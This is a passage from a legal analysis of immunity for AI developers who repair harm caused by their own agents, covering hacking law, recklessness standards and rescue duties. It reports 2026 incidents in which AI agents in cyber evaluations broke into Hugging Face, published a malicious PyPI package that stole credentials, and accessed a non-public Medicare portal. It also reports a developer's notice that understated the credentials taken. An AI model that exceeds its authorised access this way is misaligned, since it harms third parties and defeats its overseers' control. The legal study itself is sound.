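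A release does not block every claim, though. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required from a patient on admission, partly because the patient had little real choice. A small clinic with malware on its server might argue that it had little choice either, although courts usually expect a business to protect its own interests. A release also binds only those who sign it, so if the clinic's server holds a laboratory's files, the laboratory can still sue.

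### Claims that a civil immunity would not reach

The CFAA allows civil suits by victims as well as criminal charges. A victim can qualify to sue by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. A clinic that found signs of unexplained access and hired a specialist for two days could reach that figure even if the access caused no damage. Congress could grant immunity from this claim, but a state could not, because a state cannot override a federal right to sue.

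Even a federal immunity from civil suits would not stop a prosecution. A prosecutor can seek punishment for an offence whether or not the victim has a valid claim for damages, and the victim doesn't control the case. The AI platform Hugging Face reported a break-in to law enforcement in July 2026, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Withdrawing it would not have obliged the authorities to stop.

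Only a change to the criminal law would protect the engineers from prosecution. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 but never passed, would have given hacking victims a defence to prosecution for some intrusions into their attackers' computers. The owners of those computers could still have sued, which makes the bill almost the reverse of remedial immunity.

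An American statute would also not protect engineers from prosecution abroad, for example in Australia for changing files on an Australian server. Australia has its own criminal and privacy laws on unauthorised access, and the law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how they may apply when AI is involved.

The specimen clause should therefore set a condition for protecting acts on another person's computer. Part 2 could protect such acts only if the owner consents or a court authorises them. Without this condition, engineers might think the clause permits them to access the computer, and learn later that it protected the company from the clinic's lawsuit but did not protect them from prosecution.

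### How the FBI removes malicious code

The FBI has removed malicious code from private computers without their owners' consent, after getting warrants. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of organisations' email servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them weeks later. The FBI got a warrant from a federal court in Texas, copied each remaining shell it had identified, and sent the server a command to delete it. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April 2021, about six weeks after Microsoft published its fixes.

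The FBI did no more than the warrant allowed. It did not repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware, but it tried to notify the server owners so that they could do both.

A larger operation targeted PlugX, malware that, according to the Justice Department, hackers backed by the Chinese government used to control computers and steal information. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI obtained nine warrants in Pennsylvania and deleted one version of the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI used a self-delete command built into PlugX, after testing that the command would not disrupt the computers' legitimate functions. It then notified owners through their internet providers.

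The French security firm Sekoia could have sent that command earlier. It had taken over an internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions, and it had worked out how to make the malware remove itself. But Sekoia cited the legal difficulties of sending commands to other people's machines and left the decision to national authorities. French police and the FBI carried out removals in their own countries. Sekoia's position was almost the same as that of the unrelated laboratory that offers to help remove the package. Immunity from civil suits alone would have addressed only part of its concern, probably the smaller part.

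An AI developer could not get the same kind of warrant. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, lets only federal officers and government lawyers apply. Companies such as Microsoft have won civil court orders to take over internet addresses that attackers use, but an order to redirect an attacker's traffic does not authorise anyone to enter the victims' computers. To deal with those computers, the developer would have to persuade the FBI to act or ask each owner. Asking is practical with 15 owners but may not be with 4,000, and a package that spreads by the hour would keep spreading during a six-week wait for a warrant.

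### What developers did in three 2026 incidents

Three incidents in 2026 offer some evidence of which remedial acts developers use. Much of it comes from the developers themselves, who had obvious reasons to present their responses well.

OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by agents. On 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the break-in, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. It told the public on 21 July.

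Most of the containment took place on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July its staff stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down the work involving that family of models, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also helped JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, check the repairs. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' possession.

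OpenAI took one step outside its own systems. The agents had stored files in a user's account on another company's platform, and OpenAI "engaged a controlled process to preserve and remove" the publicly accessible ones. If the platform or the account holder agreed to this, the CFAA is no obstacle. If OpenAI's staff had logged in with the exposed password that the agents used, they would have had the same legal problem as the engineers at the clinic. Preserving the files also helped, because OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among them and contacted the company.

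The incident also illustrates the difference between original and added harm. On 5 July, OpenAI took an internal service offline after agents had compromised it. The company added restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day. Immunity for remedial action should not cover Hugging Face's losses on the theory that they came from a failed repair. If a repair merely fails to stop the danger, the loss that follows is still original harm, and the victim keeps its claim.

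Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. It began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three and was working with them on repairs.

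In one of these incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, the same number as in the invented example. One was a security company's scanner. Claude took credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security system removed the package before Anthropic knew about it. In its account, Anthropic describes notifying the affected organisations and PyPI, but does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems. It may not have known who they were. Removing a package from a registry does not help computers that have already run it, so a warning may have been the most useful thing those owners could get.

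The Australian case was much slower. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI first told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, when repairs and other security work were already under way. The Prime Minister disclosed the incident on 24 September.

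In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the model had retrieved some. The email may have been an honest account of what OpenAI knew at the time. But if the agency had relied on it and left its passwords unchanged, and a criminal had then used one, the agency could have argued that the warning caused part of the loss. The specimen clause would bar that claim unless OpenAI had acted recklessly or in bad faith.

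OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company pledged technical support for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts, and said that it had added network restrictions and monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more.

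OpenAI gave notice the same day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Anthropic took three days to give notice, and OpenAI took about four weeks in the case of the Medicare portal. None of these accounts describes a developer entering a victim's computer uninvited to clean it. If they are typical, a legislature that wants faster help should prioritize early warnings over protecting clean-ups inside other people's systems.

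### Working out who pays

Suppose that an agent's packages would cost their victims $100 million if no one intervened. The developer's clean-up prevents $60 million of that harm, leaving $40 million, but the clean-up is careless and causes another $10 million. The losses then total $50 million, half what they would have been without the clean-up.

Courts award damages only for losses that people have suffered, so nobody can claim the $60 million in losses that the clean-up prevented. The developer also cannot deduct that sum from the damages it owes for other people's losses. The amount it owes depends on whether it is liable for the original harm and whether it has remedial immunity. The table assumes that every victim sues, that the law recognises every loss, and that the developer was negligent in the clean-up but not reckless.

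| | Developer does nothing | Cleans up without immunity | Cleans up with immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for the original harm | $100 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Not liable for the original harm | $0 | $10 million | $0 |

In the first row, the immunity saves the developer $10 million, and the people harmed by the clean-up bear that loss instead. In the second row, the developer owes money only because it tried to help, and the immunity removes that liability.

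If the clean-up had been careful, the developer in the second row would owe nothing even without immunity, because it would not have been negligent. The developer in the first row might still owe $50 million, because a court could count the added harm as part of the original harm. Part 5 of the specimen clause would prevent this and reduce the amount to $40 million.

It also matters who suffers the $10 million of added harm. Suppose the owner of an infected system stood to lose $3 million in records. The clean-up saves the records but breaks the owner's billing program, at a cost of $200,000. Under § 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a court can reduce damages to reflect a benefit the wrongful act gave to the same interest it harmed. This owner might recover little even without immunity, and is still far better off than if the developer had not acted.

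Suppose that an accounting firm rents space on the same physical server. The package never reached the firm's files and never would have. The clean-up crashes the whole server, and the firm loses $2 million. The firm received no benefit that a court could subtract from its damages, and it has no claim for original harm because the AI system did nothing to it. With the immunity in place, the firm would bear a $2 million loss from a rescue that helped only other people.

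Courts have made people pay for damage they caused while protecting their own property, even when they acted reasonably. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a violent storm, and it battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If a shipowner whose crew acted prudently has to pay, it is hard to see why a careless developer that is reducing its own liability should not.

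A legislature could meet this objection by limiting the immunity to added harm to people the AI system had already harmed or threatened. The accounting firm would keep its claim, and the owner with the broken billing program would lose a claim that was probably worth little. But the developer would lose much of its protection for withdrawals and patches, because the people they hurt are often customers, or customers' customers, whom the system had neither harmed nor threatened.

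Immunity also makes it important to know which losses the clean-up caused. Suppose the records do not show whether the package or its removal caused $5 million of the $50 million in losses. Without immunity, a negligent developer that is also liable for the original harm owes the $5 million either way. With immunity, it has a reason to blame the removal, because it would not have to pay for losses the removal caused. If the immunity is an affirmative defence, the developer must prove that the removal caused the $5 million in losses or pay for them.

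The developer may also hold most of the evidence and may delete some of it along with the package. The FBI copied each web shell before deleting it, and OpenAI preserved the agents' files on the outside platform. A statute could require any developer that claims the immunity to preserve evidence in the same way.

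## The recklessness exception

Part 3 of the specimen clause removes the immunity if the developer was reckless. In the $100 million example, that would let the people harmed by the clean-up sue for $10 million. That gives them good reason to call any serious mistake reckless, and the developer equally good reason to call it an ordinary slip.

### Four degrees of fault

Negligence is a failure to use reasonable care. Under § 3 of the Third Restatement, a court mainly weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose checking the clinic's server for programs that need the package costs $400 in an engineer's time,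 and skipping the check carries a 1% chance of a $2 million crash. The expected loss is $20,000, which is more than $400, so skipping the check is negligent even if the engineer never thought about the risk.

The definition of gross negligence varies by state. In California it means a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. In Texas the defendant must also have known of an extreme risk. New York courts look for conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing. If one patch breaks machines in all three states, the developer could be grossly negligent in California and merely negligent in the other two.

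Under § 2 of the Third Restatement, a reckless person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone in the same position. The person must also have failed to take a precaution whose burden was so slight, compared with the risk, that the failure shows indifference. The five-minute backup that the engineers skipped after the test crash was such a precaution. A backup that took two days while the package was wiping records would not have been.

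Wilful misconduct usually requires that the person meant to do wrong or knew serious harm was probable. Congress wrote a strict version into the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which protects makers of vaccines and other emergency products. The defendant must have acted to achieve a wrongful purpose, known they had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Engineers who kept crashing servers to destroy evidence against their employer would probably meet this test.

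Under California law, a developer can be grossly negligent without being reckless. Suppose the clinic had emailed to say that its billing program needed the package, but the developer had assigned nobody to read replies. The engineers would not have known the fact that made removing it dangerous, so they might not have been reckless. But cleaning other people's servers without reading their emails could well be an extreme departure from reasonable care.

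Courts do not always keep these standards apart. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp argues that they have interpreted recklessness inconsistently for two centuries. The notes to California's jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained*, still quote § 500 of the Second Restatement, although the American Law Institute (2010) describes its newer volume as superseding comparable provisions of the old one. Section 500 requires a risk substantially greater than negligence does, but has no separate test for whether the burden of a precaution was slight. It also concerns physical harm, while much of the harm from a bad patch is financial. A drafter should therefore define recklessness in the statute. The U.S. Senate's RISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) both use the concept without defining it.

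### What negligence law already allows in an emergency

When time is short, immunity adds less protection than it seems to, because courts already consider a sudden emergency when judging whether someone was reasonably careful. Section 9 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) applies this rule to unexpected emergencies that require a rapid response.

Suppose the package reaches 20 new systems an hour and costs each owner $50,000, so that every hour of delay costs $1 million. The developer has a patch that would stop the spread, but there is a 5% chance that it has a fault that would do $20 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. A full test would find the fault but take six hours, during which the package would do $6 million of damage. Skipping the full test is therefore reasonable, and even without immunity the developer would not be liable for negligence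 in skipping it if the patch turned out to be faulty.

This calculation includes the losses of owners whom the package would reach while the developer tests the patch. Perry (2024) argues that the traditional definition of negligence ignores such harm to third parties from a precaution. In one of Perry's examples, slowing down a bus costs $50 and reduces the risk to pedestrians by $500, so a driver who doesn't slow down is negligent. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, the delay also reduces medical care by about $480. The true cost is then about $530, more than the $500 benefit. A court that applied the traditional definition to the patch might count only the engineers' time as the cost of testing, and blame the developer for hurrying.

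The emergency rule has other limits. California's jury instruction on sudden emergencies, for example, denies the allowance to a defendant who caused the emergency, as the developer of a rogue agent arguably did. A court might also decide that a company running thousands of agents should have expected an incident and prepared for one. The need for haste must also be real. California courts ask whether the facts were so pressing that "some kind of action must be taken" when doctors claim good-samaritan protection, according to *Covarrubias v. Kady*. Under a similar test, deleting a dormant file two weeks after discovering it would hardly count as an emergency response.

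Where the emergency rule applies, remedial immunity mainly protects developers from liability for mistakes that a careful engineer in the same emergency would not have made. It may also spare a careful developer a trial, but a legislature could provide some of that benefit without granting immunity, by stating in the statute that the emergency rule covers developers responding to their own systems' failures.

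### Laws written for volunteers

The California Supreme Court decided *Van Horn v. Watson* by four votes to three. Justice Baxter, dissenting in part, objected that under the majority's reading, a hiker who broke a companion's bone while lifting them up a cliff would have no immunity, but one who set the bone badly afterwards would. The statute then in force protected unpaid helpers who gave medical care in good faith, however extreme their mistakes.

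The legislature amended the statute in 2009. The version in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* now covers "medical or nonmedical care", but it no longer protects ordinary members of the public from liability for gross negligence or wilful or wanton misconduct. The amendment applied only to lawsuits filed after it took effect, which was too late for Torti. The California Attorney General points out that the statute specifies no fault standard for medical, police and emergency personnel who help without pay.

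Congress had set a similar limit in the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, printed in the United States Code's *Volunteer Protection* (2020). The Act protects volunteers at nonprofit organisations and government bodies, but leaves the organisations' own liability unchanged. A state may also limit the protection to volunteers whose organisation provides insurance or another secure source of compensation. Unlike the clinic under the specimen clause, a person hurt by a careless volunteer can therefore often sue the organisation instead.

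The United Kingdom chose not to create an immunity. Instead, the UK Parliament's *Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act* (2015) requires a court deciding a negligence claim in England or Wales to consider whether the defendant was acting for the benefit of society, took a "predominantly responsible" approach to others' safety, or was intervening heroically to help an individual in danger. The court decides how much weight to give each factor. The Act can apply to organisations as well as individuals, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015).

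| Law | Who can benefit | Effect of fault |
|---|---|---|
| California § 1799.102, as read in *Van Horn* | Unpaid people giving emergency medical care | No limit beyond good faith |
| California § 1799.102 since 2009, for lay helpers | Unpaid people giving medical or other emergency care | Gross negligence or wilful or wanton misconduct removes protection |
| Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 | Individuals receiving no more than $500 a year beyond expenses | Gross negligence, recklessness, wilful or criminal misconduct, or conscious, flagrant indifference removes protection |
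| UK Act of 2015 | Anyone, including organisations | No immunity; the court weighs the circumstances |

A for-profit developer could use little of this protection. The federal Act excludes the company, and its salaried engineers are not volunteers. Under the California statute, it could argue that the clinic paid nothing for the help, but the company paid its engineers and had a commercial interest in the repair. The reasons for being lenient with an amateur do not apply either, since the company has trained staff and is protecting its own business.

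The British approach would also hold a company to a professional standard. The Law Gazette believed *Benjamin Hetherington v Raymond Fell & Anor* (2025) to be the first High Court judgment to rely on the 2015 Act. In that case, a driver turned across a dual carriageway and hit a cyclist in an amateur club's time trial, causing severe brain injuries. The driver's insurer accepted liability but argued that the volunteers who ran the event should share the cost, because they had assessed the risks badly and put up inadequate signs. Mr Justice Ritchie judged the organisers by the standard of a "reasonably competent and reasonably informed volunteer", according to the cycling news site road.cc, and the club won. A court would probably expect more from an AI company's security team than from volunteers.

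A separate California provision, § 1799.107, is a better precedent for a developer. It protects emergency rescue personnel doing their jobs, and their public employers, unless they act in bad faith or with gross negligence. In *Van Horn*, Baxter explained this limit as a minimal standard of care suited to the rescuers' training and paid status.

### Four hard cases

A developer that ships an untested patch can rarely deny knowing that such patches sometimes break machines, so whether it was reckless depends largely on which precautions it skipped. In the example of the spreading package, suppose a ten-minute test on one machine had an 80% chance of finding the fault. The test would prevent about $800,000 of expected damage, and the delay would cost about $170,000. Skipping the test would be negligent, but $170,000 is not a slight burden, so the immunity would probably hold. If the package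 were reaching only one new system an hour, the same delay would cost about $8,000, and skipping the test would look much more like indifference.

The judge in Delta's case against CrowdStrike considered a similar omission. She allowed a gross negligence claim to proceed, noting Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. But CrowdStrike was not rushing to stop a spreading harm, so a developer in an emergency would have a stronger defense.

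The specimen clause deals badly with a developer that shuts down a dangerous model knowing that hospitals depend on it. Under § 1 of the Third Restatement, people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, even if they don't want it. A developer that knows some patients will suffer therefore causes that harm "intentionally", and part 3 removes its protection, even if leaving the model running would have killed more people. The clause should treat harm as intentional only if causing it was the developer's purpose. The recklessness test would then cover whether the developer took easy precautions, such as giving the hospitals 20 minutes' notice or keeping an older version running for them.

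The immunity could also encourage unnecessary shutdowns. Like the driver of Perry's bus, a developer may face a negligence claim for failing to take a precaution that would do more harm than good. If it shuts the model down, the immunity protects it from claims by the hospitals' patients, but if it leaves the model on, part 5 preserves the claims of everyone the model harms. A developer that thought only about liability would shut the model down.

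Now suppose the developer sends a second AI agent to remove the packages. The agent crashes a test machine, records the crash in a log that nobody reads, and continues to the clinic's server. An employer is generally treated as knowing what its employees learn at work, but agency law does not treat software as an employee or other agent. The developer could argue that it was not reckless because nobody at the company knew of the risk. California's AB 316 stops the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but does not clearly settle whether the company is treated as knowing what the agent recorded.

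The clinic could reply that the developer was reckless when it sent the agent without limits on what it could delete, especially if the agent used the same model that had planted the packages. But it would be simpler for the statute to treat the developer as knowing whatever its clean-up agent recorded. Otherwise the developer would face less legal risk using an unsupervised agent than an engineer who might notice the crash. This rule would give the developer a reason to have the agent stop and alert someone when a test fails. It would still allow developers to use agents, which may be the only practical way to clean 4,000 systems quickly.

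A delayed warning may fall outside the immunity altogether. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that its agent took a clinic's passwords, but waits until after its financial results on Thursday to say so because it fears for its share price. On Wednesday a criminal uses one of the passwords. The clinic's loss comes from the theft of the password, which is original harm, so the immunity does not apply. The clinic still has to show that the developer owed it a warning, which may be difficult if the loss is purely financial.

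If the developer had told the clinic on Monday that no passwords were missing, the false reassurance would be an act, and the developer might claim immunity for it. The claim should fail because the developer did not act in good faith to contain the harm. The developer might still argue that sending an honest email would have been a heavy burden because it would have cut the company's market value by $5 billion. A court would probably reject this argument, but the statute should specify that damage to a developer's reputation or share price does not count as a burden.

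### Proving what a company knew

One engineer at a company may see the test machine crash while another, unaware of this, runs the removal on the clinic's server. Perhaps neither is reckless alone. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case over unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. Several courts have refused to do this when deciding whether a company had the state of mind required for securities fraud. A remedial immunity should specify which approach applies. Adding knowledge together encourages the developer to have its engineers share what they find, but the company could also be treated as reckless when a message arrives a minute too late. A fair compromise would count information that the company had a reasonable opportunity to pass on.

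Managers who do no technical work can also be reckless. In *Fenimore v. Regents* (2016), a case about the neglect of an elderly hospital patient, a California appeal court accepted that a jury could find that knowingly breaking staffing rules to save money was worse than simple negligence, as quoted by Justia. By analogy, if executives cut the incident-response team after it had warned that it could not test patches safely, the clinic could cite their decision, as well as the engineer's, as evidence of recklessness.

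The clinic would want the test results, the approval for the removal, the engineers' messages, the agent's logs and any list of the programs that needed the package. The times of these records matter because a warning that arrived after the removal doesn't show what the engineers knew before it. The records can also help the developer. A note such as "full test takes six hours, 20 new systems an hour, shipping now" is good evidence that the engineers weighed the risk.

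Written warnings are evidence that a developer knew of a risk, so a developer might tell its engineers not to write them. A legislature could reduce this incentive by requiring a developer that claims immunity to produce a short record of the risks it considered, the precautions it skipped and its reasons. In an emergency, the record could be a few lines in a chat channel. A developer that kept no record would have to prove that it was not reckless.

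### Whether earlier recklessness should count

The specimen clause leaves unclear whether part 3 concerns only the remedial decision. Suppose the developer recklessly released the agent, ignoring a test in which the agent had planted the same package, and then cleaned up with only ordinary carelessness. The clinic could argue that the reckless release caused the crash, since without it there would have been nothing to remove.

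If the exception counted earlier recklessness, it would help the accounting firm on the shared server, which has no claim for original harm. It seems wrong to make that firm bear the cost of a clean-up that the developer's recklessness made necessary. But engineers deciding whether to help would then have to predict how a court would judge the agent's release, and the developers with the most harm to contain might be the least sure of protection. Developers can also be sued for the original harm where the law recognises those losses, so a reckless release can still be expensive.

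The 2015 British Act requires a court to consider how responsibly the defendant behaved throughout the activity in which the alleged negligence occurred. This favours the defendant, and the trade-union law firm Thompsons warned in its *Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Bill briefing for Public Bill Committee* that it could leave injured people without compensation. A defendant's general record, good or bad, is a weak reason to excuse a particular careless act or to withdraw protection from a careful repair.

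It would be better to judge the remedial decision separately but include the preparation for it. If a developer knows that it cannot reverse its patches and that it could cheaply build a way to do so, its failure to build one contributes to the added harm. The engineers would already know about that weakness when deciding whether to act. Limiting whose claims the immunity bars would better solve the accounting firm's problem.

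### A lower or a higher threshold

Many protections for helpers do not cover gross negligence, including those for oil-spill responders and, in Germany, for people who act to avert an imminent danger. Under this limit, the clinic has a claim against a developer that is extremely careless but does not know enough to be reckless. The developer also has a reason to find out what it might break, whereas under a recklessness test it can benefit from ignorance, as with the unread email about the billing program.

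The main objection to a gross negligence standard is that the term is vague and states define it differently, while a patch can reach every state in an hour. Jurors who have seen a hospital lose its records may also find it easy to call the mistake extreme. A federal statute could address the first problem by adopting one definition and giving examples, such as changing another person's system without any test, backup or check of the owner's replies when there was time for one. It could not remove hindsight bias, but a recklessness standard has the same weakness, because jurors must decide whether a risk was obvious after they have seen it come true.

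Developers could ask for a stronger immunity that only wilful misconduct would remove. Engineers in an emergency nearly always know that their repair might break something, and a plaintiff's expert can nearly always name a five-minute step they skipped. If that is enough to reach a jury, the immunity may not reassure the people it is meant to encourage. A wilfulness test would let courts dismiss more claims early.

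A wilfulness test would also protect the engineers who skipped the backup after the test crash, as long as they meant no harm. A five-minute backup barely delays a rescue, so there is little reason to excuse skipping it. New Law Journal's *No hero* (2014) reports that injury lawyers complained that even the British Act, which gives no immunity, would encourage recklessness. The complaint seems exaggerated for an Act that only lists factors for a court to consider, but it would be fair against a wilfulness test. If early dismissal is the aim, a legislature could instead require the plaintiff to identify, before the case proceeds, the skipped precaution and the evidence that the developer knew of the risk.

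Gross negligence, defined by statute, is the better threshold for a developer repairing harm caused by its own system. The developer resembles a paid rescuer more than a passer-by, and it has the resources to read the messages it receives. An unrelated laboratory that offers to help has a stronger claim to the recklessness standard because it is a true volunteer.

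## When starting to help creates a duty to continue

A fault exception deals with repairs that went wrong, whatever level of fault the legislature sets. The owners of the six systems that the developer never reached have a different complaint, which is that the developer began a clean-up and didn't finish it. One of them has since lost its records to the package.

The common law gives such an owner a claim in some circumstances, but it rarely obliges a helper to finish. The usual duty is to avoid leaving people worse off than if the helper had never started. A helper can often meet that duty by telling them in good time that it is stopping.

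### What the owner has to prove

The main rule is § 323 of the Second Restatement, which appears in full in Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*. It applies to anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. The helper is liable for physical harm caused by failing to take reasonable care in providing the service, but only if that failure increased the risk of the harm or the other person was harmed because they relied on the help.

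The opinion in *Bjerke v. Johnson*, a Minnesota case, reviews the case law on undertakings and finds no decision that required an explicit promise. But a New Jersey jury instruction, *Undertaking voluntarily assumed* (2015), makes clear that the duty extends only as far as the undertaking. The developer could therefore argue that it undertook nine separate clean-ups, but not a tenth. That argument would be good if its engineers had worked through the systems one at a time and told nobody else, but poor if the company had announced on its website that it was removing the package from every affected system.

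Under section 42 of the Third Restatement, careless help increases a risk only if it leaves the risk higher than it would have been without any help. Suppose the package has a 30% chance of wiping an owner's records. If the developer never reaches that owner's system, the chance is still 30%, so the developer has failed to lower the risk but has not raised it. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), the California Supreme Court rejected a motorcyclist's claim for a similar reason. He had crashed at a junction where private companies were supposed to install traffic lights but had not yet done so. Their delay left the junction as dangerous as it had been before.

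If the engineers switched off the tenth system's security software to examine the package, then left without switching it back on, the chance of losing the records might rise to 50%. In that case, the system's owner would not need to show reliance.

Reliance means that someone acted differently because of the help, usually by giving up some other protection. In *Beury v. Hicks*, a householder testified that she told a crew of tree trimmers she was worried about a tree. She was told not to worry, and that someone would check it the following summer if it did not leaf. The case went to the jury on the theory that reliance on the trimmers' undertaking had caused harm to a third person. An owner who left the package alone because the developer was dealing with it could argue similar reliance.

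The people harmed may not be those the developer was helping. A laboratory that keeps files on one of the six systems can rely on § 324A of the Second Restatement, which Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS* quotes, or on § 43 of the Third. These sections protect third parties on the same two grounds, and also when the helper took over a duty that someone else already owed to the third party. If the system's owner had promised to keep the laboratory's files safe, and the developer told the owner that it would handle this instead, the laboratory might succeed on this third ground. California divides the test into five elements, which Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists, but the substance is the same.

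All these sections cover only physical harm, so the doubt about whether wiped records count as physical damage matters here too. An owner who lost only money would probably have to base a claim on a promise instead.

### When a helper may stop

Under a comment to § 323, a helper may normally abandon the effort at any time, for any reason, unless the help has left the other person worse off. This can happen if the half-finished help has increased the danger or if the person gave up other chances of getting help. If neither has happened, the developer could stop simply because the clean-up was costing too much.

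Not all states accept this. According to LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, some forbid a rescuer to abandon a rescue, while others allow it if the victim is no worse off. In LawShelf's example, a rescuer moves an unconscious man off a pavement where people could see him, and then leaves. The rescuer is liable under either approach, because nobody else is now likely to find the man. The engineers who left the security software off are in a similar position. They face less legal risk if they leave a system untouched than if they leave it half repaired.

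The rule is stricter for someone who takes charge of a helpless person. In *Farwell v. Keaton* (1976), excerpted in *The Duty Problem*, a gang beat up a man named Farwell. His friend Siegrist gave him ice for his head and drove him around for about two hours while he fell asleep in the back of the car. Siegrist parked at Farwell's grandparents' home, could not wake him, and left him there for the night. Farwell died three days later. The Michigan Supreme Court restored a jury's verdict against Siegrist, partly because he had taken charge of Farwell and then left him without telling anyone that he needed help.

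Section 44 of the Third Restatement builds on cases like this. Someone who stops helping a person in their charge must take reasonable care not to leave that person worse off. If the person is in imminent danger of serious physical harm, the helper must also take reasonable care to address that danger before leaving. This second requirement comes closest to a duty to continue, since it applies even if the helper hasn't made anything worse. It would seldom apply to a software repair, because a company with an infected server is not a helpless person. A court might extend it if a developer's engineers had locked a hospital's staff out of the system that sorts emergency calls, and patients depended on the engineers to restore it.

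### A watchman, a lighthouse and a traffic accident

In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a train hit a truck at a crossing in Cleveland and injured Stewart, a passenger in the truck. No law required the railroad to keep a watchman there, but it did, and Stewart knew it. The watchman gave no warning until it was too late, and Stewart took the lack of a warning to mean that the crossing was safe. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment in his favour. The court said that because the railroad had voluntarily provided a watchman and led travellers to rely on him, it could not end the practice without taking reasonable care to warn them.

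The court added that a traveller who had never heard of the watchman would probably have no such claim, because the watchman's absence would not have misled them.

An AI developer can create the same kind of reliance without promising anything. Suppose it emails customers whenever its monitoring system detects an agent behaving strangely, then stops the emails to save money. Customers who assume their agents are working properly unless they get an alert may supervise them less closely. The developer probably had no duty to offer the alerts, but it should tell customers before it stops sending them.

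*Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) arose after a tug towing a barge of fertiliser ran aground on an island off Louisiana and seawater damaged the cargo. The cargo's owners and others sued, alleging that a lighthouse's light had gone out because Coast Guard staff had not properly checked the equipment. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead by five votes to four. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, and sailors relied on the light, it had to use due care to keep the light working. If the light failed, the Coast Guard had to use due care to find out and then either repair it or warn people that it was out.

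The choice between repairing and warning matters for developers because a warning lets the owner of an infected system hire someone else, just as it lets a ship's captain steer by other means. Neither *Erie* nor *Indian Towing* required the defendant to keep providing the service forever.

The claim usually fails without reliance or increased risk. In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), a piece of a passing truck's brake drum went through a car's windscreen and hit a passenger in the face. Highway patrol officers came to help and investigated. The passenger later complained that they had not taken witnesses' names or tried to catch the truck driver, which left her with almost nobody to sue. The California Supreme Court held that these facts did not create a duty. The officers had not caused her predicament or made it worse, and she had not alleged that they said anything to make her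 rely on them to gather evidence for a lawsuit. The court let her amend her complaint in case she could allege that.

Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes a more recent California case with the same result. After a head-on collision, a driver repeatedly told paramedics that she was unhurt and did not want help, although they warned her that she might have injuries that had not yet caused symptoms. They left, and she had a stroke. The paramedics owed her no duty of care, because she did not allege that they had increased the harm or the risk of it.

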